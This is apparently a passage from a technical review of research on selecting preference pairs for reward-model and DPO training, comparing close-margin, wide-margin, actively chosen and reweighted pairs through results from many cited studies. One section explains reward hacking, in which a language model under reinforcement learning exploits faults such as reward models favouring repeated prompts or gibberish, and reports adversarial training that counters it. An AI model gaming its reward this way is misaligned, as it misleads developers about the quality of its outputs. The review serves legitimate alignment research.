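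Yang and colleagues then ran three rounds, each with 10,000 prompts, and sent 5,000 pairs per round to the judge. The model improved in all three rounds when they sent the closest pairs, but with random pairs it improved for one or two rounds and then got worse. They also varied the number of prompts per round, always selecting the closest pairs.

| Prompts in rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Win rate, PairRM as grader (%) | Win rate, GPT-4 as grader (%) |
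| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 / 10,000 / 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 19.57 | 13.11 |
| 15,000 / 10,000 / 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

Saving most of the labels for the last round gave the worst results with both graders. A likely reason is that each round's model writes the answers for the next round, so early improvements also improve the later data.

### Two ways to be uncertain

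Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason to request labels for close pairs. Their goal is to identify the preferred answer in every pair of a pool with as few human labels as possible. The learner has a range of plausible values for each pair's margin. Suppose the range is 0.5 to 3.5 for one pair and −0.4 to 0.6 for another. Another label is more useful for the second pair because its range includes zero, so the label can still settle which answer is preferred. Many earlier methods would choose the first pair because its range is wider, even though every value in that range is positive and the preferred answer is therefore already clear.

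Close pairs also take many labels to settle. By Zhao and Jun's bound, the number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the true margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number. Zhao and Jun assume that no pair is an exact tie. On a pair like number 6 in the first section, where half of the readers prefer each answer, the learner could collect labels forever without settling the pair.

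### When wide gaps work better

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite result to Yang and colleagues. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models. A group of small networks predicted each answer's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. A selection rule then picked one pair of answers per prompt. A large language model rated both answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average became the chosen answer.

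The researchers used each set of labelled pairs to train a new reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO. The table shows their reported gains converted into scores. The last column is the average score on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

| Pair that the rule picks | Reward model on RewardBench 2 (%) | Language model, average of four tests (%) |
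| --- | --- | --- |
| Two random answers | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | 51.4 | 52.9 |
| A likely best answer and a likely worst one | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap | 62.9 | 62.6 |

The second rule selects pairs with a large difference between the highest and lowest plausible probabilities that one answer wins. This difference is greatest when the predicted scores are uncertain and the margin is near zero, so the rule is a form of hard-example mining. For reward models, it did about as well as random selection, because the difference on RewardBench 2 was below the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues count as meaningful. For DPO, it did worse than random selection. Selecting pairs with large predicted gaps worked best in both cases.

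The source of the answers may explain much of the conflict. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, one language model wrote all eight answers. Its margins were a poor guide to the judge's verdict, and a large margin often didn't mean a large difference in quality. In the other experiment, the answers came from a pool of 30 language models, and a large predicted gap usually meant that one answer was good and the other much weaker. The judge can label such a pair reliably, and in DPO the language model also learns from a strong chosen answer. Neither experiment varied the pool while holding the rest fixed, so this explanation remains untested.

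*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. But the selection rule picked the prompts with the most uncertain answers and then the pairs with the largest margins, so the study did not test the closest pairs. Active selection did protect one weak model, Gemma-2B. With a judge specialised in safety, Gemma's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed under active selection.

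### Letting mistakes steer the search

Finding where a reward model is wrong requires an outside label, because the model's margin only shows where it is uncertain. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues used human-checked pairs to find more pairs of the kind their reward model gets wrong. They started with 40 million pairs from public datasets, whose existing labels varied in quality.

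The first stage ran for eight rounds. Annotators checked a small share of the pairs, and language-model judges labelled others for training. The reward model then judged the human-checked pairs. Let p be the probability that it gave to the answer the annotators had chosen. For each of these pairs, the pipeline retrieved k similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

k = 8 if p is at most 0.5

k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is above 0.5

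Under this rule, a mistake brings in 8 new pairs, a correct answer at p = 0.6 brings in 4, and a correct answer at p = 0.9 brings in 1. A confident mistake at p = 0.05 brings in as many new pairs as a narrow one at p = 0.45, whereas mining by uncertainty would skip the confident one. Language-model judges then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.

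The second stage covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs without further human work. If the reward model gave the existing label a probability p above 0.5, the pair kept its label. Otherwise, the language-model judges decided. This rule differs from a very loose confidence filter because p measures the model's support for a label from another source. A pair with p = 0.52 keeps its label because two sources agree on it. With pseudo-labels, the rule would keep every label, because a model's confidence in its own label is never below 0.5.

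Liu and colleagues added a check by a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. In one version, they flipped the labels that failed the checks and trained on those pairs too. To test the filtering, they asked people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs.

| Models that decide | People agree with the kept label (%) | People agree with the flipped label (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
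| Two earlier public reward models | 71 | 60 |
| Reward model from the first stage | 78 | 79 |
| Model trained only on human-checked pairs | 84 | 88 |
| The last two together | 86 | 92 |

The two earlier models scored 72% and 61% alone, and combining them brought no improvement over the better one, so agreement between models is not enough by itself. Most of the gain came from the model that had learned from careful human labels. Requiring agreement with another model added only 2 to 4 points.

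Liu and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed, and the results favour better labels over more labels. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model. In the first round, curation by language-model judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the judges similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points. After eight rounds, the reward model scored 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 when the pipeline relied only on the reward model and language-model judges.

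"Human curation" here includes a lot of help from software. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also had search engines, language model assistants and a description of what to look for, it raised the score by 3.2 points.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. But Liu and colleagues didn't compare retrieving hard pairs with retrieving pairs at random under the same labelling budget, so their results are much stronger evidence for the value of outside labels than for the value of choosing hard pairs.

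### Routing unfamiliar pairs to a stronger model

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did compare targeted and random selection at equal numbers of judge calls. They trained a pairwise reward model with 8 billion parameters on about 6,800 human-labelled pairs. It produces a margin and a separate uncertainty score

u = √(1 + λv)

where v is the variance of the model's prediction and λ is a constant. The variance is large when few training pairs resemble the new one. If u is below a threshold, the reward model's margin stands. Above the threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length and can also declare a tie.

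A small margin alone doesn't send a pair to the judge. If the training data contain many pairs like number 6, the margin is near zero but u is low. A stronger judge could not settle the readers' disagreement over such pairs, so calling it would waste money. If the training data contain no proofs of a certain kind, u can be high even when the margin is wide, and a stronger judge may well be more accurate. The two signals still overlap somewhat, because the method divides the raw margin by u.

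The table shows accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, the test of subtle faults from the previous section. The random rule sends the same number of pairs to the judge.

| Test | Share sent to the judge (%) | Accuracy, by uncertainty (%) | Accuracy, at random (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 9.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1 | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
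| RM-Bench | 10.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Without the judge, the reward model scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, scored 92.3% and 88.1% on its own. Sending it the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved most of the possible gain on RewardBench.

DeepSeek-R1 takes longer to judge uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls takes more time with uncertainty routing. When 24.1% of the RewardBench pairs went to the judge, the whole test took 540 seconds with uncertainty routing and 361 with random routing. Excluding the reward model's own running time, uncertain pairs took about 70% longer than randomly chosen ones. Uncertainty routing was still more accurate for about the same running time, reaching 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random routing reached 89.1% in 541.

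Xu and colleagues also used the combined system to train a language model by reinforcement learning. With about 18% of comparisons going to the judge, the trained model had a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user questions. The win rate was 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% without the judge. Gaps this small could be chance, since another run that randomly routed 6.4% of comparisons to the judge produced a win rate of 26.5%, lower than with no judge.

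Xu and colleagues used the judge's verdicts directly to train the language model and did not train the reward model on them. The experiment therefore shows that an uncertainty score can find a reward model's mistakes, but not whether training on the corrected labels would improve the reward model. They leave that question to future work.

### Searching for confident mistakes

Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for any answer that scores highly, including bad answers that exploit a fault in the reward model. This problem, known as reward hacking, involves mistakes that mining for small margins would miss. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to find such answers on purpose. It earns

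score from the target reward model − λ × score from a second reward model

provided that the target scores the answer above the average for that prompt. With λ well above 1, the best strategy is to write answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. A filter keeps the answers for which the disagreement is unusually large.

No annotator then has to label the pair. The unusual answer is marked as rejected, and an ordinary answer with an above-average score is marked as chosen. Suppose the target scores the ordinary answer 0.5 and the unusual one 2.5. Its own pseudo-label would favour the unusual answer with 0.88 confidence, so a filter at 0.8 would keep the wrong label. The label from Bukharin and colleagues favours the ordinary answer, and its loss of 2.13 is about three times the highest loss a pseudo-label can have.

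The method found faults in three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the unusual answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs, respectively, so up to about a fifth of the automatic labels for each model may have been wrong.

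Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data in each of two rounds. The RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, and its Chat Hard score rose from 61.2% to 64.0%. The benefit was larger in reinforcement learning, where the language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from later adversarial methods. The trained language models changed less from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

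Disagreement between the two reward models worked as a label only in extreme cases. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 for deliberately misleading answers but −0.05 for answers from an ordinary language model, where it was almost useless for identifying bad answers. The method also can't detect an answer that both models mistakenly score highly.

### Using both kinds of label

*CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combines self-training with an outside judge for mathematics and physics problems. A language model solves each problem eight times. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the chosen one, and a solution with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. The pair normally keeps this pseudo-label if the most common answer appears often enough, and a threshold of about four or five times out of eight worked best. The pairs with the least agreement go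 to a judge, GPT-5, which can see the correct solution.

CoAct also sends the judge some pairs with high agreement, choosing those whose problems least resemble the ones it has already verified. This found mistakes more often than choosing the pairs with the lowest agreement among the supposedly reliable ones. On three sets of problems, 83 to 87% of the pseudo-labels chosen for unfamiliarity were wrong, compared with 70 to 74% of those chosen for lower agreement.

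The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B after four rounds, with 300 judge labels per round. The middle two rows use CoAct's selection.

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | MATH (competition mathematics, %) | WebInstruct (physics, %) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge labels on random pairs | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| Judge labels on selected pairs | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| The same, plus reliable pseudo-labels | 41.2 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
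| The same, plus newly written problems | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Pseudo-labels added nearly five points on GSM8K but almost nothing on MATH, where the model was right too rarely for agreement to be good evidence that an answer was correct. The gains also depend on the starting model. With the stronger Qwen3-4B, all the selection methods scored within 1.3 points of each other on GSM8K.

*CoAct* includes a theorem about such mixtures. If a random share ε of N pseudo-labels is wrong, the set is worth roughly N × (1 − 2ε)² correct labels. At 90% accuracy, a pseudo-label is worth about 0.64 of a correct label. At 55%, the level Yang and colleagues found on the closest pairs, a developer would need about a hundred pseudo-labels to replace one correct label. The formula does not apply to systematic mistakes, which CoAct's check for unfamiliar problems is meant to catch.

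### The judge's costs and mistakes

Human labels cost the most. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and each pair takes between ten seconds and five minutes. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. They suggest budgeting $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from guided language-model judges and $0.01 for a pair in the automatic second stage. Adversarial training has no labelling cost but took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

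Close pairs probably cost more than average to label. Yang and colleagues counted every label as equally expensive, though they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to annotate. If people slow down on close pairs as much as DeepSeek-R1 did on uncertain ones, a budget for 10,000 random pairs would pay for only about 6,000 close ones.

The judge is also least reliable where the reward model most needs help. Liu and colleagues re-labelled their human-checked pairs using several methods and measured each method's agreement with the original labels.

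| Labelling method | Objective questions (%) | Subjective questions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model judges alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without language models to assist them | 81 | 76 |
| Language-model judges with human curation and retrieved examples | 93 | 84 |

On subjective questions, unguided judges are right 63% of the time, so they help a calibrated reward model only on pairs where its confidence is below 63%. For a pair at 0.55, the formula in the second section gives an expected push towards the truth of 0.045 with the model's own label, 0.125 with the unguided judges and 0.335 with the guided ones. The judges' figures are probably too high, because the agreement rates are averages over all subjective pairs and the closest pairs must be harder to judge.

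Disagreement among people can cancel the benefit of actively selecting which pairs they label. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mostly tested active selection with a program that always labelled simulated behaviour correctly. When many crowd workers supplied the labels instead, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection.

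Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by prioritizing objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarding any pair the annotator could not decide. As a result, most of the hard pairs that reached their reward model were ones it got wrong but a careful reader could decide, like the faulty proof in pair 4.

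## Close pairs with fixed labels

In most preference datasets, a person or a strong model compares each pair of answers once, and nobody revisits the label. The developer still has to decide whether to train on the difficult pairs. Unlike a new pseudo-label, a fixed label can contradict the model being trained, so training on a difficult pair can correct a mistake or, if the label is wrong, introduce one.

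Nearly all the experiments on this question train language models with DPO. DPO uses the same logistic loss as reward models, so a wrong label affects the margin in the same way, and findings about which labels a model can learn may carry over. But a language model also learns to write from the chosen answer, so a good answer can help it even when the comparison is uninformative. Researchers also judge the language model by the answers it writes, usually with a win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, whereas a reward model only has to pick the better of two answers.

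### Dropping the hardest pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured each pair's difficulty with models that had not been trained on it. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and recorded each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. A high loss means that models trained on similar data tended to prefer the answer marked as rejected. The resulting order had a correlation of about 0.93 with the order in which models learned unseen pairs during training, and it varied little between runs.

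They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback and the smaller Argilla-7k. All four performed better when trained on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or the easiest 60% of Argilla-7k than on the full dataset. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order.

Selective DPO, the method they built on this result, trains on the easiest half of the data in order of difficulty. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on UltraFeedback.

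| Training | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1 | 18.2 |
| The same, with labels corrected by a reward model | 15.4 | 19.1 |
| The same, with softened labels | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 24.9 |

The difficulty measure is also the second term of RHO-LOSS. Choosing images by that term alone did much worse than random selection on CIFAR-10, but with that rule the model trained on only the easiest tenth of each draw, whereas Selective DPO keeps half of the data. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping too few pairs worsened the results.

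Dropping hard pairs lowered math scores. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised its score to 28.6%. The other three models lost between 1 and 6 points. Part of Mistral's drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. But many of the harder pairs involve calculation, so a difficulty filter can remove a whole skill from the training data.

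### Limited capacity or wrong labels

Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs do harm because they exceed the model's capacity. To test whether wrong labels were the cause instead, they flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. If most of those labels had been wrong, flipping them should have helped, but performance still dropped when training reached those pairs.

This test is weaker than it looks, because flipping labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong, and a much smaller share could make these pairs harmful. Suppose 160 of the 400 hardest pairs in a dataset have wrong labels. Flipping all 400 corrects those 160 but makes the other 240 wrong. Flipping also can't correct pairs on which readers split evenly, since neither label is right. The researchers ran the test with only one model, Mistral 7B, and one dataset, Argilla-7k.

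The second row of the table is a fairer test because a reward model chose which labels to flip. The gain was less than one point, which is evidence against wrong labels being the main cause. But the reward model is probably least accurate on the hardest pairs, so it may have missed many wrong labels there.

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from three sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers trained each model on Argilla-7k, going from easy pairs to hard ones, and fitted a curve to the win rate to find its peak. The peak came at 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. If the harm came from a fixed set of bad labels and every model ranked the pairs equally well, the peaks should have come at the same percentage.

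But models of different sizes probably don't rank the pairs equally well. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. A model that predicts the correct labels well will have a high loss on almost all of those pairs, so they end up in the last 15% of the order and the peak comes near 85%. A weaker model spreads them over the last third or more, mixed with correctly labeled pairs it finds difficult, and its peak comes earlier. Wrong labels alone could produce the same shift. More data also means more training steps here, and larger models may benefit from longer training for other reasons. Ranking the pairs once with the largest model, then training all three sizes in that order, would separate some of these explanations.

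The examples that Gao and colleagues print suggest that both explanations are partly right. Around the 60% mark, where Mistral's performance began to fall, the labels are correct but the tasks are hard, such as adding two long numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the end of the order, the researchers think the labels are probably wrong. In one pair, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer just adds the punctuation, while the chosen one also describes the coast at length. Flipping the hardest 40% affects both kinds of pair. A more capable model could learn from the first kind as labeled, but the second kind needs its labels corrected before anyone trains on it.

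The most relevant result for reward models is Gao and colleagues' side finding that the language model's implied margins were larger and more often correct after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. This suggests that leaving out hard pairs can also improve a model's judgement of answers, though the researchers claim to have established their principle only for DPO.

### Imitating the better answer in a close pair

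In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that close pairs are useful but that DPO is the wrong way to train on them. They count a pair as close if language models gave its two answers similar ratings when the dataset was built. When they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three groups, the pairs with the largest rating gaps gave the best results and those with the smallest gaps gave the worst.

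Their explanation is likelihood displacement, a side effect of DPO. DPO rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, and the model can widen that gap while making both answers less likely. If the log-probability of the chosen answer falls by 2 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the gap grows by 3 even though the model is less likely to write the better answer. Close pairs are prone to this because their answers are often similar, so making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too.

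MixDPO first applies DPO to the clear pairs, from the largest rating gap to the smallest. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the close pairs, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one. On UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs counted as close.

| | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate (%) | 9.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
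| Llama 3 8B, win rate (%) | 16.8 | 30.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard (%) | 20.4 | 20.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled win rate (%) | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B, win rate (%) | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2.0 but scored below ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama. The table also casts doubt on Selective DPO. Pang and colleagues used the difficulty scores that Gao and colleagues released, but found no gain in the length-controlled win rate with either model. They used a different judge, GPT-4.1, so their percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, but a robust improvement should appear with either judge. With Llama, the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled rate did not rise, which suggests that longer answers account for much of the gain. Gao and colleagues also note that their method favours longer answers.

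The gain from MixDPO depends heavily on which pairs count as close. Raising the rating-gap threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced Llama's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, where about half of the pairs counted as close, the rate was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Defining close pairs by a reward model's margin instead gave 7.1%, below ordinary DPO. When Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that DPO trained on the closest pairs and fine-tuning used the next-closest, the rate fell to 8.7%. MixDPO is weak evidence for a general rule because it works only with one threshold and one measure.

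Even if the gain is real, it can't carry over directly to reward models. MixDPO discards the comparison in a close pair and keeps only a good answer to imitate. A scalar reward model doesn't write answers, so without the comparison it has nothing to learn from the pair. It also doesn't have the problem that MixDPO solves, because lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change its predictions.

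Pang and colleagues also tried DPO on 2,000 pairs of equally rated answers, for which the preference label is nearly arbitrary. Llama's win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both answers were good and to 7.6% when both were bad. Mistral's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% with good answers and to 1.9% with bad ones.

### Two kinds of margin

Some researchers recommend training on pairs with large margins and others on pairs with small ones. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that the two recommendations refer to different margins. The explicit margin comes from a separate reward model that scores both answers. When it is large, the label is probably right. The implied margin comes from the language model being trained. When it is small, that model hasn't learned the preference yet. Yang and colleagues, discussed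 in the previous section, chose pairs with a small implied margin and had another model label them.

A good training pair should therefore have a large explicit margin and a small implied one. Huang and colleagues combine the two in a single measure:

alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implied margin|

The first three pairs below are invented, and the fourth comes from the paper.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implied margin | Alignment potential |
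| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, and not yet learned | 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Clear, and already learned | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Close for both models | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wrong label | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

In the fourth pair, the reward model preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points and the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without the absolute values, the score would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average for the dataset, and this wrongly labeled pair would be among the first selected for training. With the absolute values, the score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the pair is unlikely to be selected. When the researchers selected the top 10% of pairs by each version of the score, GPT-4 agreed more often with the labels of the pairs selected using absolute values.

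The measure provides this protection by avoiding pairs on which the two models strongly disagree, whichever one is right. If the reward model had been right and the language model confidently wrong, the score would also have been 0.7, and training would have missed a mistake worth correcting.

Using this measure, Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000. They trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. Training on these pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6.2 for Gemma 2 9B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting only for a large explicit margin or only for a small implied margin also beat random selection, but by less.

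This measure doesn't work for a reward model that labels its own data, because the explicit and implied margins would be the same number and every pair would score zero. A second model has to supply the explicit margin. Otherwise a single margin has to indicate both how reliable the label is and how much the model still has to learn.

### Gaps that are neither small nor extreme

Two studies varied the explicit gap and found that the largest gaps weren't the best. In *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter language model rated answers from 0 to 9. The answers came from 17 open models, including the 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers then trained with DPO. On average over six benchmarks, training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 scored 1.29 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more.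 Pairs with a gap of 1 therefore did about four points better than the widest pairs.

The quality of the chosen answer mattered more than the gap. With the mix of gaps held fixed, training on pairs whose chosen answer was rated 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points better than training on pairs whose chosen answer was rated 6 or lower. When the researchers added their rules one at a time to a set of 14,000 pairs, requiring moderate gaps raised the average from 42.15 to 42.60, and also requiring high-quality answers raised it to 43.96. That second gain probably depends on the language model learning to write from the chosen answer, so it may be smaller for a reward model.

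Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had a language model write 200 answers to each prompt and a reward model score them. The usual method trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. But as the number of answers grew from 5 to 200, this method did not steadily improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The researchers therefore picked seven answers per prompt: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. For each of four starting models, they trained a separate version on each of the 21 possible pairings.

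The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The gaps are in standard deviations, and the first gap is an estimate that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

| Chosen answer against rejected answer | Gap | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best against worst | about 5.5 | about 45 |
| Two above the mean against two below | 4 | 48.2 |
| Two above the mean against one above | 1 | 34.6 |

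The best gap is smaller than the maximum but still very wide. On a bell curve, two randomly chosen answers differ by four standard deviations or more only about once in 200 pairs. The result is therefore evidence against using the most extreme pairs, but it doesn't support using close ones. Training loss was lowest on the best-against-worst pairs, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. A plausible reason is that the worst of 200 answers often has an obvious fault, such as breaking off early, which the model rarely produces and learns little from avoiding.

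Close pairs did well in *AIR* and badly here. The studies use different scales, and a gap of one rating point between answers from different models may be easier to learn than a gap of one standard deviation between answers from the same model. The close pair in the table also has a good rejected answer, so DPO trains the model away from something it does well. A reward model trained on that pair would only learn to rank one good answer slightly above another, so the poor DPO result is weak evidence about how useful the pair would be for reward training.

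### Pairs that divide the annotators

A close pair can also reflect real disagreement, and there is evidence on this from reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses four datasets with several judgements per pair to compare majority labels, which record only the winner, with soft labels based on the share of votes.

The table shows results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a test built from human preferences. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded outcome. Lower scores are better, and predicting 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25.

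| Training data and labels | RewardBench accuracy (%) | PPE-P accuracy (%) | PPE-P Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7 | 59.3 | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9 | 57.1 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4 | 60.9 | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7 | 60.3 | 0.285 |

Soft labels gave better probabilities on human preferences than majority labels with both datasets, but they raised RewardBench accuracy with one and lowered it with the other. The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels had a worse Brier score than guessing, even though it picked the preferred answer more than half of the time. This matters for self-training because an overconfident seed model lets more wrong labels through a confidence filter. During reinforcement learning, the model trained on majority labels also led to reward hacking sooner than the one trained on soft labels.

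An ordinary reward model can represent a divided vote only with a small margin, which looks the same as a small difference in quality that everybody agrees on. Fang and colleagues therefore give each answer a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which reflects how much opinions of it vary. The probability that answer 1 wins is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is 0.92. If both are 2, it falls to 0.64, although the difference in average quality is the same.

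Comparisons alone can't determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. The researchers addressed this by adding a rough grade of poor, middling or good for each answer, which they obtained from another reward model or a language-model judge. With these grades, RewardBench accuracy rose to between 78.4% and 82.1% on MultiPref and between 79.9% and 83.8% on HelpSteer3. Without them, the model with standard deviations did about as well as an ordinary one. Some of the gain may be knowledge passed on from the stronger models that supplied the grades.

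Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each answer's mean score penalises answers that divide opinion, and this led to better choices when the reward model picked the best of several answers. With a multiple of 1.28, for example, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 would score 0.72 and lose to one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which would score 1.12. A developer who dropped every pair that divided opinion would have little data for learning these standard deviations.

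### Learning how much each pair should count

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each pair instead of deciding in advance whether close pairs are useful. They start with equal weights, train a reward model, and measure its loss on a small set of trusted pairs, called the target set. They then work back through the training steps to calculate how a slight change in each weight would have changed that loss. They raise the weights whose increase would have reduced the loss, lower the others, and repeat the process.

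In one test, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on about 155,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The target set covered science, mathematics and coding. The loss on separate test pairs from the same fields was 0.557 with learned weights and 0.663 with equal weights, which is hardly better than the 0.693 from predicting 0.5 every time. Methods that kept only the pairs they estimated to be most valuable did less well than learned weights. When they kept only a small share of the data, the selected pairs increasingly favoured longer answers, which may have taught the model to rely on length.

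The weights also helped with unreliable labels. Driss and colleagues mixed 45,000 human-labelled pairs with 110,000 labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. With equal weights, the mixture did no better than the human labels alone, but with learned weights it did better than either source alone. Weights on pairs from suspected bots fell as the weights were learned.

The main results show how the weights respond to the source and subject of a pair, but they don't show whether easy or hard pairs get more weight. The formula for a small training step suggests that neither kind should be favoured across the board. The effect of a training pair on a target pair is proportional to

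(1 − p) × (1 − p′) × overlap

where p and p′ are the probabilities that the model gives to the labelled answers in the training pair and the target pair, and the overlap measures how much widening one margin also widens the other. With the same overlap, a training pair at p = 0.3 has 14 times the effect of one at p = 0.95. If its label is right and the pair is relevant, its weight should rise much faster. If the label is wrong, the overlap is likely to be negative and the weight should fall just as fast. So hard pairs should end up with both the highest and the lowest weights, while easy pairs stay near the starting value. This is only a rough guide, because Driss and colleagues got better results by looking back over long stretches of training than over single steps.

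Weights learned with the smallest model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. This is some evidence against Gao and colleagues' argument that a pair's value depends mostly on the model's capacity, since weights from a model 14 times smaller should then have been a poor guide. The evidence isn't decisive, because much of the gain probably came from finding pairs in the right subject, which are useful to a model of any size.
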